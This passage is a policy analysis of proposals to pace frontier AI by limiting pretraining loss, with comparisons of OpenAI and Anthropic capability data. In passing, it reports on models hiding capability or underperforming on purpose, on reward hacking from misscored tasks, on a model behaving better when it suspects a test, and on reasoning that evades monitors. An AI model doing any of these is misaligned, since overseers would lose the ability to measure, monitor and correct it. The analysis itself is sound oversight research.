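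The exact acceleration is uncertain. 机器之心 reports that METR's estimates range from about 4 to 10 times, and that a broad index of capabilities did not speed up as much. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI had acknowledged its test sample was small. The figures may also not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026.

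Anthropic's data give some independent support for OpenAI's acceleration. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki. The two companies test on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's loss as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for a model from April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Loss therefore fell about 2.4 times as fast between April and November 2026 as it had between 2023 and early 2025. The comparison is rough and ends with an internal model, but it shows that the acceleration was not purely a quirk of OpenAI's test.

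Kaplan's post also shows that Anthropic's delay did not affect the November model, which was the company's most capable and was already in use by its staff. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability, compared with 179.4 for the strongest Claude model on sale. Someone who worries mainly about AI speeding up AI research should therefore be more concerned about this model than about the one Anthropic has delayed.

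### GPT-4o and o3

A limit on loss can miss large improvements. Kaplan made this point by comparing the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, created by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). 机器之心 reproduces the figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
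|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability. If companies had been barred from going below a text-prediction loss of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not the weaker GPT-4.5. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

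Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually provides "a lower bound on model capabilities" but not an upper bound. A very low loss is good evidence that a model is strong or soon will be, but a model with a high loss could also be strong, because later training may have added a lot of capability.

Faisal overstates the disagreement by presenting the post as a rejection of OpenAI's plan. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a problem, and his proposed limits would use "other measurements" as well. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Lorica likewise thinks AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual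 measures of performance.

Kaplan also thinks loss is "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*). If he is right, most pause proposals and AI laws use the worse metric, since they count training operations. On the day Kaplan's post appeared, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer. Some of these models were at the frontier when they were released.

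The AI Risk Evaluation Act would apply only above 10^26 operations, so it would have missed most of the year's Claude models. The Sanders bill and PauseAI both use a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish did not say how many models fell below that, but developers will probably need fewer operations each year to get the same result. This would affect PauseAI's pause less, because it doesn't rely on computing power alone.

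### Making a model look worse

A company that wanted to get around a limit on loss would have to make its model appear to predict badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an assessment from the AI Futures Project, describes an extreme way to do this. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −log 0 is infinite, its loss would be infinite.

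Auditors would notice that, but a developer could do the same thing more subtly. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each one a probability of one in a billion. The loss on each is about 20.7, so together they raise the average by about 0.02. That would nearly cancel a year of OpenAI's progress at its pre-2026 rate, and users would hardly notice.

Kaplan describes more realistic methods, which 机器之心 lists. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on some other objective, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. None of these has to weaken the finished product. Companies could also use them for legitimate reasons, so an auditor might struggle to say what counts as cheating.

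Kaplan thinks companies would lose more by manipulating a capability score than by manipulating pretraining loss. Customers don't care about pretraining loss, but a company that made its finished model do worse on coding and reasoning tests would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it. That is a good reason to prefer capability scores for enforcing a limit, as long as the model isn't underperforming on purpose.

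Either way, someone outside the company has to check. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal any abilities the company had hidden. They think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test for all the leading companies, which would deal with the differences in text and units. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of this work, but Pachocki did not say who would decide whether a company had crossed the line.

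### Pushing companies towards reinforcement learning

If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A developer might take a small, cheap base model and train it much more heavily on tasks, or even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks, and a mistake in scoring just one of them can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

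Kaplan offered some evidence that better-pretrained models are easier to align. Anthropic gave four recent models of different sizes the same training after pretraining, then scored each for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Claude Fable 5.2. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan warned the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be facing a test, so its lower score may reflect better behavior during tests rather than better alignment.

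OpenAI has found, however, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Nobody has compared the two dangers directly. Anthropic has a strong pretraining program, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Kaplan's argument counts against limiting only pretraining, but not against stopping both kinds of training. A company that could neither pretrain a better model nor train existing ones further to do more would have nowhere to shift its effort. As with any pause, the terms would have to allow alignment researchers' small retraining experiments.

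### Better algorithms in reserve

A limit on loss would stop companies from using better training methods but not from discovering them. The unused methods would form an algorithmic overhang, like the backlog of chips that critics of a pause have warned about since 2023, and this overhang could grow faster. MIRI's treaty draft cites an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so after two years the unused methods would be nine times as efficient as those in use. Over the same period, at the historical rate, chips would come to provide about 1.7 times as much computation per dollar.

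Larsen and colleagues point out that rivals could steal the unused methods, and that a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Catching up after a short limit ends could also cancel all of its benefit. Suppose companies would otherwise build a dangerous model in January 2029, and they hold loss steady throughout 2027. If they keep improving their algorithms that year and use everything they have learned in 2028, the dangerous model could still arrive in January 2029. Alignment researchers would have gained no time and had less experience with the models in between.

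In practice, companies would probably not catch up completely, because they use their best models to help find better algorithms and those models would be weaker. The AI Futures Project also argues that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that governments might lift the limit gradually or not at all. It still strongly prefers restricting algorithmic research as well. MIRI's draft treaty includes such restrictions, and they are what make it so intrusive.

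Overall, they think OpenAI's proposal "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that does research better than any human. Such a system could probably help build even more capable ones despite the limit. They would still welcome an imperfect standard now, because people could correct and extend it later.

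### Moving chips to safety research

Governments or companies could instead limit the computing power used for capabilities research. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 35% to serve customers. If it moved half of its capabilities chips to safety research, capabilities researchers would have half as many chips and safety researchers seven times as many. The company would also find fewer algorithmic improvements, because researchers need large experiments to find them, so the algorithmic overhang would be smaller.

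This arrangement would suit people who want a slowdown for the sake of alignment research, because the same decision slows AI development and gives alignment researchers more resources. Someone who considers alignment hopeless could still support the arrangement for the slowdown. However, the company would keep all its chips and could move them back to AI development within days. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every way of slowing AI leaves some capacity that could be used to speed it up again.

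| Way of slowing down | What builds up or stays available |
|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | Better training algorithms |
| Moving chips from capabilities to safety research | Chips that the company can move back |
| Waiting before using a new model | A finished model that is stronger than those in use |

Companies would also be tempted to relabel capabilities research as safety research, since the boundary between them is blurred. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that would hold up despite this. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. That would be easy to enforce, but it would leave the company no reason to use its remaining chips for safety.

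They propose exempting narrow safety work and narrow product development, among other things, and counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because they would rather restrict some harmless research than let useful capabilities research through. They would also exempt anything that takes very little computing power. The rule would not restrict an alignment researcher who used a few chips to study the inside of an existing model. Work on improving training on human ratings would probably count as capabilities research, which is reasonable given that this technique improved chatbots.

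### Does pacing meet the demand for a pause?

Amodei's version clearly doesn't amount to a pause, since he explicitly rejects one. Pachocki's could come much closer to one, depending on where companies set the limit. If they set it at 0.60 on OpenAI's scale, they could go on as before for most of 2027, even at the recent rate of progress. If they set it at 0.73, they would have to stop lowering loss almost immediately, and they could start again only after reaching the milestone, not on a fixed date.

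Even the stricter limit would leave out much of what the campaigns want. PauseAI asks for democratic control as well as safety, and a limit on loss would not give the public a say. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would enforce limits on both stages of training and on research. ControlAI wants lawmakers to ban superintelligence, and a loss limit could help enforce that ban only if somebody knew roughly where superintelligence begins. The Future of Life Institute's statement would keep the ban until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe, whereas a milestone could satisfy only the companies.

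The companies' interest in the outcome makes this worse. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for alignment "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that is ahead benefits from an agreement that stops others from overtaking it. Anthropic's stock market debut, on 19 November, was the largest on record and raised $81 billion.

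Self-interest can't explain everything, though. OpenAI helped its competitors by publishing its losses, and Anthropic gave up some of its lead by delaying a model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that moving so many researchers to safety work was a sacrifice. A limit that suits the leading company may still make everyone safer. But a company shouldn't judge its own milestone, and Anthropic's history with its scaling policy gives advocates good reason to want an outsider to do it.

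The choice of milestone would largely determine how long the limit lasted. "Understand and monitor" is easier to meet than "align", because a company might get very good at catching misbehavior without knowing how to prevent it. Suppose the milestone were a monitor that catches 99% of forbidden actions. If agents attempted 10,000 of them in a month, the monitor would miss about 100. That might be tolerable today, but much less so if the next models were capable enough for one missed action to be disastrous.

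A company that wanted to resume pretraining would have a strong reason to pay for research on monitoring and interpretability, since only progress there would lift the limit. Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can ever control a superintelligence, could support a limit tied to proof of control and expect it to be permanent, whereas a limit tied to a monitoring score might last only a few months.
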